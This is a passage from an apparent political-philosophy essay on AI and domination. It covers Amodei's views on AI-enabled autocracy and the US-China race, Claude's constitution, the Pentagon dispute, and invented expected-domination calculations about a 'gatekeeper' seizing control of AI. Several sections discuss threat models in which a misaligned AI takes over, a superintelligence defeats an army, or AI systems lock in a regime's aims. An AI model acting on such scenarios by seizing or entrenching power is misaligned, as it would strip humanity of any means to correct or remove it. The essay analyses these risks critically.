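In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's list of the four most worrying tools: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and AI for strategic decisions. Amodei thinks today's autocracies are limited because they need humans to carry out their orders, and most humans will refuse to do some things. Mowshowitz thinks the list shows too little imagination, because an AI that can break into any computer system in the world, as Amodei supposes, could do many things more alarming than reading people's messages.

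Such a regime might outlast earlier dictatorships, which have usually ended, or at least softened, when the dictator died, his inner circle split, his subjects revolted or a foreign power intervened. The Soviet Union became much less murderous after Stalin's death, and China after Mao's. A ruler with loyal AI would need no inner circle and could stop most revolts early. His regime might also survive his death if he left AI systems in charge with instructions to carry on. In a 2022 paper on AI and lock-in, Finnveden and colleagues argued that institutions run by AI could keep to a fixed set of aims for millions of years by storing many copies of their instructions and checking them against one another for errors.

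That is a claim about what is technically possible. A real dictator might not trust a machine with his whole regime, and if he did, it might not share his aims. Rival states would also have AI and might use it to undermine him. But even a small chance of a regime that lasts for thousands of years adds an enormous amount to expected domination.

### Must democracies win the race?

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." His main concern is China, which he considers second only to the United States in AI, although he accepts that Chinese people are the most likely to suffer. In June he wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be as outmatched as medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He concludes that democracies must stay ahead. Anthropic makes the same case in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, arguing that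 whoever leads can shape the rules for everyone, and that democracies have a large lead in computing power and should not waste it.

Amodei advises against selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. He compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then boasting that Boeing made the casings. He also wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and defends its members. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs but would have to reject AI-powered repression. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards, and the coalition would try to make staying outside less and less attractive.

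In January Amodei called even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", but by September he wanted to slow it down within a limit. Bauschard (2026) summarises that limit in *The Race to What?*. Companies in democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects, because if they slowed more, China would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the rest of the argument more than he supports it. It isn't clear what counts as a lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more factories using AI, and drones need minerals, engines and trained crews as well as software. Bauschard also finds a contradiction between Amodei's worry, in his writing on safety, that AI will escape human control and his assumption, in his writing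 on China, that it will obey the Chinese government.

The race could also cause the conflict it is supposed to prevent. If the Chinese government believed that an American company was about to gain a permanent advantage, it might act first, for instance by attacking Taiwan or sabotaging American projects. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics gave this warning.

Even a democracy that won the race might not remain one. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that it hardly matters which country builds superintelligence first. If DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, built it and the head of the project refused to hand it over, the president could send in the army, but the superintelligence could defeat the army. Congress would have even less recourse. If democracy survived, it would be only because whoever controlled the system allowed it. The essay allows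 that democracy might avoid this outcome if AI improves slowly and stays widely distributed, or if the superintelligence itself protects democracy.

One reader objected that DARPA doesn't have that kind of culture and would hand the system over, as Oppenheimer handed over the atomic bomb. This may well be right about DARPA, and the early Roman dictators showed that a strong custom can be a real control. But Oppenheimer couldn't have defeated the US Army with his bomb, so his handover didn't test the custom. The same reader pointed out that more than 95 per cent of the world's people are not American and would have no say in what happened next, even if the handover went perfectly.

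Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint. Amodei thinks it would be worse still if countries used AI to gain power over other countries, and Mowshowitz answers that the country most likely to try this is presumably the United States.

A republican can accept part of Amodei's case. If China could overpower Taiwan or Japan at will, it would dominate them even if it never attacked, so they need enough strength to make an attack fail. But this argument for self-defense doesn't justify a lead so large that no other country can resist, because a country with such a lead would dominate all the others, however democratic it was at home. The coalition is better than a single winner because its members could restrain each other, but countries outside it would have few ways to restrain it.

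Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. China could use the pause to catch up. But the United States could still restart with a smaller lead if talks failed, while it couldn't undo a race that had already produced a superintelligence.

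### Would secure power make a ruler better?

If someone is going to win, perhaps it would not be so bad. The boldest defence of concentrated power appeared in an online debate in 2026, and it denies that power corrupts. It runs roughly like this:

1. Most people wish others more good than harm. Powerful people are probably somewhat worse than average, but most of them also care about somebody.
2. What makes rulers cruel is the fight for power. A king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family, so he had good reason to strike first.
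3. Greed and ignorance caused much of the rest. Russian nobles kept their serfs because freeing them would have been ruinous. Khrushchev believed a regional party chief who promised to triple meat production, and who then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed.
4. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, no need for anyone's labour and an adviser that told the truth. Making everyone rich would cost almost nothing. Over decades or centuries of safety, most such rulers would become better people.
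5. The alternative is worse. If many people had AI that could invent new weapons or build a stronger AI, one of them would eventually use it. Preventing this would require watching everybody, which would concentrate power again.

The author expects good or very good results in 90 to 99 per cent of cases and a truly horrible ruler in 1 to 10 per cent. The author would rather slow down or not build such AI at all, and proposes concentrated power only as the least bad practical option.

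The opponent in the debate brought up Leopold II, who was good to Belgians while his agents in the Congo worked people to death. He behaved very differently depending on how much power he had over his subjects. A defender can reply that Leopold wanted rubber, and that a ruler with a superintelligence would not need to take anything from anyone. But the early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour either, and this did not protect them. A ruler might also not want a truthful adviser, since rulers have generally preferred flattery and could order a machine to flatter them.

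The claim that secure power improves people is hard to test, because no ruler has ever been secure in this sense. Fear plausibly makes rulers worse, but it is much less clear that comfort makes them better, and plenty of safe, rich people show little interest in moral growth. The 1 to 10 per cent figure is a guess, as the author more or less admits, and even 1 per cent is a lot if the result is permanent and affects everyone.

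A republican can't use the estimate, because it measures how likely the ruler is to want to hurt people, and Lovett and Pettit exclude that kind of probability from domination. A kindly slaveholder's slaves are unfree however unlikely he is to hurt them. The argument also makes the problem worse, because it needs a ruler whom nobody can threaten, and the security that is supposed to make him kind leaves everyone else defenceless. Democracies have found a way to make losing power less frightening while keeping rulers removable. A defeated president has to leave office, but he can return safely to private life, so he has little reason to murder his rivals.

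Someone who cares mainly about outcomes will find this irrelevant. Suppose that spreading powerful AI widely carried a 30 per cent chance of killing nearly everyone, while a single ruler carried a 5 per cent chance of something equally bad. Most people would rather live comfortably under a ruler than die as free citizens, and it would be strange to refuse the ruler because of what he could do but almost certainly wouldn't.

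A republican could grant this if the numbers were right, since freedom need not be the only thing that matters. People would then be giving up their freedom to stay alive, and nobody should tell them they were still free. But even someone who cares only about outcomes has a reason to want checks on the ruler's power. If the ruler's character had been misjudged, nobody could remove him, whereas voters who misjudge a president can correct the mistake.

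### Claude's constitution and the Pentagon

Anthropic has tried to make the AI itself refuse to help people seize power illegitimately. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. Much like La Boétie, Anthropic reasons there that people who seized power illegitimately have needed many others to cooperate. It wants Claude to think of itself as one of those many hands and refuse, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

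Claude is supposed to judge whether power is legitimate by asking whether someone is gaining it by a fair process or by fraud and coercion, whether courts, elections and a free press can still check it, and whether that person is acting openly. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Anthropic tells Claude never to do, whatever the argument for it. A republican would recognise most of this, especially the question about checks.

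One difficulty is that the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company also trains some specialised models that don't fully fit it. A more fundamental difficulty is that Anthropic wants Claude to accept correction and retraining through legitimate channels, so the people who wrote the refusal could also remove it. Making the refusal permanent would prevent this, but it would also make any mistake in it permanent. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* raises the same problem about a superintelligence built to protect democracy. The public depends on Anthropic's good faith as long as nobody outside the company controls what the model will refuse to do.

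Anthropic, which had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

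Each side reasonably feared the other. An army that relies on Claude depends on an unelected private company that could change how the model behaves. A government with no limits on its use of Claude could watch its citizens in ways lawmakers never anticipated. Anthropic's red lines do not remove this second danger. The AI news site The Decoder has pointed out that Claude runs in classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to track down migrants, and that Amodei's products could therefore help strengthen autocracy at home.

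Amodei had written in June that he worried AI could not safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". A contract is a poor way to act on that worry, because the company can offer different terms next year and the government can switch to a supplier with fewer restrictions. The laws he proposed in the same essay would work better. If Congress banned autonomous weapons at home and stopped agencies from buying Americans' data in bulk, neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic could waive or rewrite those limits.

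## The four dominators compared

A gatekeeper would defend its power as a smaller evil than the powers it prevents. The table compares all four dominators on the factors in Lovett's formula for expected domination. The entries are rough judgements, and people who follow AI closely will disagree with some of them.

| | Choices affected | People subject | Duration | Chance of removal | Probability of arising |
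|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | Who may build advanced AI, and potentially much more | Everyone | Until it decides the danger has passed | Low, unless others keep the means to remove it | Certain once it succeeds |
| Misaligned AI | Nearly all | Everyone | Possibly permanent | Almost none | Disputed |
| Race winner | Nearly all | Everyone outside the winning group | Until a rival catches up, if one ever does | Low | Disputed |
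| Authoritarian state | Political choices and many private ones | Its own people, and perhaps those of other countries | Decades so far, possibly far longer with AI | Low, though many such states have fallen | Already exists, but may or may not spread or become permanent |

The gatekeeper looks best in the column on choices. If all it could do was inspect data centres and stop large training runs, most people would hardly notice it. But an organisation that can make every government obey it on AI could probably make them obey it on trade or borders too. Its power would be narrow only if it were unable to do this, and a promise not to isn't enough.

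A gatekeeper that controlled only AI would leave an authoritarian state's secret police in place, so people living there would have two masters, the state and the gatekeeper, instead of one. The gatekeeper could still stop the state from using AI to rule people abroad or to make itself impossible to overthrow.

The table has no column for good intentions because a master who means well still dominates. A gatekeeper can score better only if its power is narrower, ends sooner or is easier for someone else to remove. The last column counts against it because its domination is certain once it succeeds, while the domination it prevents might never have happened.

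### When the gatekeeper is the race winner

A group of governments might be able to stop dangerous AI projects by controlling the supply of advanced chips. A single company or country would more likely need an AI system so strong that nobody could resist it, and once it had such a system it would already have won the race. It would differ from any other winner only in what it intended to do with its lead, and republicans don't count intentions in its favor.

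An actor in this position can easily mistake the threat it poses for a reason to act. Suppose three companies each have a 5 per cent chance of winning the race and gaining unchecked power. One of them considers taking control of AI to protect everyone from the winner, and puts that danger at 15 per cent. But 5 of those 15 points come from the chance that it wins the race itself. It could remove those 5 points by putting its own system under somebody else's control, without stopping the other two companies. They might then become more likely to win, so the total danger might fall by less than 5 points, but the company still can't count all 15 as a threat from others.

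A gatekeeper that relies on a superintelligence also has to align it. If the system is misaligned, the gatekeeper will have started the takeover it wanted to prevent.

### A hundred years with and without a gatekeeper

The following numbers are invented. They describe an average person over the next hundred years, and a year of complete domination counts as 1. If nobody takes control of AI, there are three dangers:

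- A misaligned AI takes over, with a probability of 10 per cent and an intensity of 1. This adds 0.10 × 1 × 100 = 10 dominated years.
- A race winner gains unchecked power, with a probability of 15 per cent and an intensity of 0.8. This adds 12.
- An authoritarian state gains power over the person, with a probability of 5 per cent and an intensity of 0.9. This adds 4.5.

The total is 26.5 dominated years. This assumes that nobody dominates the person in the remaining 70 per cent of cases, which slightly favours inaction because ordinary institutions are never perfect.

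Now suppose that a gatekeeper acts and prevents all three. Its power has an intensity of 0.6 and lasts for at least ten years, which makes 6 dominated years. After that there is a chance *q* that it never gives the power up, which adds 90 years at 0.6, or 54. Otherwise it hands over to lawful institutions that still have a little unchecked power, which adds 90 years at 0.05, or 4.5. The expected total is

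6 + 54*q* + 4.5(1 − *q*) = 10.5 + 49.5*q*

Someone who wants to minimize domination should approve of the gatekeeper if *q* is below about 32 per cent and object if it is above that. The total is 20.4 when *q* is 20 per cent and 30.3 when *q* is 40 per cent.

If the gatekeeper got credit for its character, as the council was tempted to give Mrs Hale, a 2 per cent chance of abuse would reduce its 0.6 to 0.012, well below the 0.05 for the lawful institutions. Unless those institutions also got credit for their officials' character, the best outcome would then, strangely, be for the gatekeeper never to hand over.

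The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Break-even *q* |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| The gatekeeper is as powerful as a race winner (0.8) | 21% |
| Shared vetoes and channels of appeal halve the gatekeeper's intensity (0.3) | 84% |
| The gatekeeper's first period of power lasts five years | 36% |
| Misaligned AI is 2% likely | 16% |
| Misaligned AI is 30% likely | 73% |

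Halving the gatekeeper's intensity helps much more than halving its first period of power, because most of the domination comes from the case where its power never ends. The estimated likelihood of a takeover by misaligned AI matters just as much. Two people could agree on every other number, including a *q* of 40 per cent, and still disagree about whether to act because one thinks a takeover is 2 per cent likely and the other 30 per cent.

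The result also depends on how far ahead people look. Over twenty years, inaction leads to only 5.3 dominated years, and the gatekeeper already brings 6 in its first ten, so acting can't be worthwhile whatever *q* is. Defending a gatekeeper on these numbers means asking people to accept a master now for benefits that arrive mostly after a decade or two.

All this assumes that the gatekeeper succeeds. If a failed attempt left everything as it was, the chance of failure wouldn't change which option was better. But a failed attempt could easily make things worse, for example by frightening rivals into racing faster, as Critch feared. If failure made each of the three dangers 1.5 times as likely, the total would rise to about 39.8. With *q* at 20 per cent, a minimizer should then support the attempt only if its chance of success were at least about 68 per cent.

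### If the misaligned AI kills everyone

If we change one assumption, so that a misaligned AI would kill everyone at the start of the century instead of ruling them, the total for inaction falls from 26.5 to 16.5. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone can be dominated only if they are able to act on their beliefs and desires. The dead cannot do this, so the AI adds no dominated years.

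Acting still produces 20.4 units of domination when *q* is 20 per cent. So someone who only wants to minimize domination would support the gatekeeper if the AI were going to enslave everyone but would have to oppose the gatekeeper if the AI were going to kill everyone, which is surely the wrong way round.

Counting undominated years gives a better answer. A year at an intensity of 0.6, for example, counts as 0.4 of an undominated year.

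| | Expected years alive | Dominated years | Undominated years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gatekeeper, the AI rules people | 100 | 26.5 | 73.5 |
| No gatekeeper, the AI kills people | 90 | 16.5 | 73.5 |
| Gatekeeper, *q* = 20% | 100 | 20.4 | 79.6 |
| Gatekeeper, *q* = 40% | 100 | 30.3 | 69.7 |

Someone who wants to maximize non-domination should support the gatekeeper if *q* is 20 per cent, by 79.6 to 73.5, whether the AI would rule people or kill them.

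The two aims diverge here because the choice changes the total number of years that people live, as does a decision that changes the size of a future population. Dominated and undominated years can therefore both increase. The gatekeeper adds 10 expected years of life, of which 3.9 are dominated and 6.1 are undominated.

Domination has always been easier to define than non-domination, which may be why Lovett's goal in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* is to minimize "avoidable" domination. The word "avoidable" doesn't help, because extinction would avoid all domination. The better reply is again to compare institutions only for people who will be alive in any case, and to treat the badness of killing them separately.

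Maximizing undominated years also has an odd result. Inaction scores 73.5 whether the AI enslaves everyone or kills them, even though most people would much rather live under a master, with some hope of a decent life, than die.

Pettit's test of whether people can look each other in the eye suggests a third way of counting, in which a year is either free or not. A year under the gatekeeper at 0.6 then counts as not free, and a year under the lawful institutions counts as free. When *q* is 20 per cent, the average person gets 72 free years with the gatekeeper and 70 without it, but having the gatekeeper is worse if *q* is above about 22 per cent. This method also counts death and slavery the same.

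None of these counts is enough as the only standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pettit's reasons for giving freedom priority as more or less pragmatic. He argues that a political theory works best with few central values, and that promoting freedom brings many other benefits. That argument is reasonable for ordinary policy, but it fails when the option with the least domination is the one most likely to kill everyone, because then the other benefits don't follow.

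Many people who favour a pivotal act mainly fear extinction. Their argument is serious, but it is about survival, and they can't base it on the goal of minimizing domination.

### Verdicts on the constraint reading

At a *q* of 40 per cent, both a minimizer and someone who treats non-domination as a constraint would reject the gatekeeper. At 20 per cent, the minimizer would approve, because 20.4 dominated years is less than 26.5, but someone with a constraint would not. An absolutist would reject the gatekeeper whatever the numbers, and someone with a threshold would want it to prevent far more domination than it imposes. Even if the gatekeeper were certain to hand over after ten years, it would impose 10.5 dominated years to prevent 26.5, which is unlikely to meet anybody's threshold.

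The gatekeeper's case differs from that of the moneylender and the two sisters, where a third man had to lose his freedom for their benefit. The people under the gatekeeper are also the people it protects, so Nozick's point that people are separate has less force. Each of them might accept the bargain if offered it. But this doesn't answer Forst's objection, because nobody offered them the bargain and the gatekeeper chose the odds for everyone.

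The extinction case can reverse which of the two readings is more permissive. A threshold view makes exceptions for catastrophes such as a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies, so it might well permit the gatekeeper when a minimizer forbids it. A strict absolutist would still forbid the gatekeeper, but might allow force against the dangerous project itself, as Kant would allow the raid on the general's weapons. Keeping the rest of the world under control for ten years afterwards would need some other justification.

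That justification might be that the gatekeeper is founding a lawful order. Kant thought people may force one another out of a lawless condition, and AI developers seem to be in one, since they have no common authority over them and each decides for itself what risks everybody else will run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that without law, people live at the whim of "the momentarily stronger party", a description that fits an AI race fairly well. It also quotes the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that well-framed laws are "introductive of liberty". If so, someone who uses force to bring in such laws may be creating freedom that nobody had before.

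But Kant requires the founder to come under the new laws together with everyone else. Ten years of unchecked power followed by a good chance of a handover does not meet this condition. A founder might meet it by immediately setting up an independent authority, placing its own AI under that authority and giving the authority the means to enforce its decisions. The intensity of the founder's power would then be well below 0.6 from the start, and *q* would no longer depend on the founder's word. Kant's objection to forcing states that already have their own legal orders would still apply. On his view, the founder could compel AI companies that had no lawful authority over them, but governments would have to join voluntarily.

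### How often do people give up exceptional power?

On the goal reading, the verdict depends heavily on *q*, for which there is some historical evidence. The early Romans are the most encouraging case. By Wilson's count, only one dictator in 66 broke his mandate by trying to stay too long, which would put *q* below 2 per cent, but modern rulers have done worse.

Presidents with term limits are a useful comparison because they know in advance when their power is supposed to end. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020) followed 234 incumbents in 106 countries from the year 2000. About a third of those who reached the end of their term tried to stay, and about two-thirds of those who tried succeeded, so more than a fifth stayed past their limit. Outside the strongest democracies, about half tried. If two-thirds of them also succeeded, roughly a third stayed, which is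 almost exactly the break-even point in the example.

Most of these leaders tried to amend the constitution. Others replaced it, found a successor they could control, delayed elections or asked friendly judges to reinterpret the term limit. None simply ignored the constitution. Colombia's constitutional court was the only court to stop an attempt, and courts more often helped the leaders. When attempts failed, it was usually because of widespread popular resistance, as in Burkina Faso, where protesters burned down the parliament. A written date for giving up power therefore offers little protection if the person in power can rewrite it and nobody can resist.

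Emergency powers can remain in effect long after the emergency they were meant for. In 1973, a US Senate committee found four outdated national emergencies still in effect, including Franklin Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, as Becky Little recounts for History.com. Congress ended all four and passed new rules in the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and another renewed it in November 2025. The Brennan Center's June 2026 list, *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, records more than 40 renewals in the preceding year.

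This is less alarming than it sounds, because most of the renewed emergencies concern foreign sanctions. According to Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, presidents have long used the sanctions law as a routine tool of foreign policy. Some emergencies do end, as when Congress terminated the one for Covid-19 in 2023. A declaration gives a president access to powers in 137 legal provisions, some of them frightening, but Goitein finds surprisingly little abuse before 2019.

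This restraint lasted four decades, but it depended largely on presidents' willingness to keep exercising it. It gave way in 2019, when Donald Trump declared an emergency to build a border wall after Congress had refused the money. In 2022 Joe Biden tried to use emergency powers to cancel student debt, and the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump declared nine more emergencies in the first eight months of his second term. When a 30-day limit on his control of Washington's police was about to run out, he said he would declare a national emergency to keep it, though according to Goitein no emergency power allows this.

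A power can also remain after the ruler who created it leaves. Viktor Orbán introduced a migration emergency in Hungary in 2016. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) reports that the government of his successor, Péter Magyar, extended it in September until the end of the year, although the conditions that could justify it were absent. EconoTimes' *Hungary Ends Emergency Rule as EU Flags Unfinished Reforms* (2026) reported in November that the country had ended its emergency regime, but this may have been a different emergency, since Hungary has sometimes had several in force at once. A gatekeeper that kept its promise to hand over its power might likewise leave people subject to the same power, held by someone else.

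The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* describes how Turkey's government used the emergency after the failed coup of 2016 to purge the courts and the civil service and to change the constitution. President Erdoğan technically gave up his emergency powers when the emergency ended, but since 2018 the new constitution has allowed him to govern by decree without one.

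The Institute chose five countries where democracy had already declined, so its cases can't show how often this happens. Lührmann and Rooney (2020) looked at 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 in *Autocratization by Decree* and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. This may be partly because leaders who already want more power look for emergencies to declare, and because a severe crisis can damage a democracy by itself.

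Many governments also behave well. In *Pandemic Backsliding*, Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz judged in April 2020 that the Covid-19 response put democracy at high risk in 48 countries and at low risk in 47, based on factors such as whether the new powers had time limits and whether the legislature kept working. These were forecasts, but they suggest that the design of a power matters as well as the character of the person who holds it.

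A coup is the closest match to a gatekeeper that acts without permission. Goemans and Marinov (2008) found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 put their leaders in power durably, while most of those between 1991 and 2001 led to competitive elections within five years. They attribute the change to outside pressure after the Cold War, especially on countries that relied on Western aid.

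A political scientist who worked with Justin Hoyle on a study of coups since 1989 doubts this explanation. The researcher reports in The Conversation that juntas withdrew from executive power in half of 32 cases, often only narrowly, and that dependence on aid made no discernible difference. In the twelve cases the pair examined closely, the army's unity behind the junta mattered most. Armies tended to stay united when the soldiers had acted against a threat to the country, to public order or to the army's own interests. This suggests that a gatekeeper would be less likely to step down, since its staff would all believe that they had just saved the world.

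More recent coups have gone worse still. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, cite a finding that coup leaders between 2002 and 2020 held power for a median of 22 days before transferring it. But by March 2026, none of the eleven African coups since 2020 had restored civilian rule, although the latest were only months old. In Chad and Gabon, the coup leaders held elections to confirm themselves in office. A majority of people in the African countries surveyed would accept a military takeover if elected leaders abused their power, but most of those who support one want the soldiers to hand over to a new elected government and return to barracks, which the recent coup leaders have not done.

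### Can an actor trust its own estimate?

By choosing a suitable precedent, an actor could defend a *q* of 2 per cent, 20 per cent, 50 per cent or nearly 100 per cent. In the example, an actor that believes *q* is 20 per cent should not have acted if it is wrong by 13 points, and nobody can estimate a quantity like this so precisely.

The historical figures are probably also too low for a gatekeeper, because most of the people they cover gave up power under pressure. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, crowds and parliamentary staff resisted, some of the security forces hesitated, and the attempt collapsed overnight. Such resistance would have little effect on a gatekeeper that could overrule every state and didn't need soldiers.

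A gatekeeper, however, could plan its handover for years, which few coup leaders do. It might even build AI systems that would carry out the handover if it later changed its mind, using the same technology that could lock in a dictator's instructions. But this would work only if the gatekeeper made itself unable to change those systems and other people could check that it had.

Without such a device, sincerity is not a good guide to whether someone will give up power. *The Broken Promise*, a book chapter on coups, discusses soldiers who promised democracy but established dictatorships. Some were carried away by victory and began to fantasise about what they could do next. Others worked out that a loyal dictator would serve them better than an elected government. Many may have meant their promises at first. When a laboratory's leaders ask themselves whether they would hand over power, they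 are trying to predict what they or their successors will want after ten years in which nobody could tell them no.

There is also a selection problem. Suppose five laboratories could each take control, and the true *q* for every one of them is 40 per cent. Their own estimates are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 per cent, which average to the true value. Each will act if its estimate is below 32 per cent. Three hold back, but two are willing to act, and one is enough. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that the one that acts is the one that most underestimates its own *q*. If an actor's equally well-informed rivals are unwilling to act, it should take that as evidence that its own estimate is too low.

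A low *q* may also bring back the credit for kindness that republicans refused to give. If the gatekeeper will hand over power only because it is good, then its goodness has lowered its expected domination. This doesn't quite contradict the republican view. A Roman master who freed his slaves out of kindness did end their domination, but until then they were still slaves, and those who expected to be freed had even more reason to stay on his good side. In the same way, a gatekeeper's good character may shorten how long people are dominated without making them any less dominated in the meantime.

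If other people can remove the gatekeeper, *q* falls for a different reason, and the gatekeeper's power is also less intense while it lasts. The gatekeeper's estimate of its own character then matters much less, because those people can end its power even if it has changed its mind.
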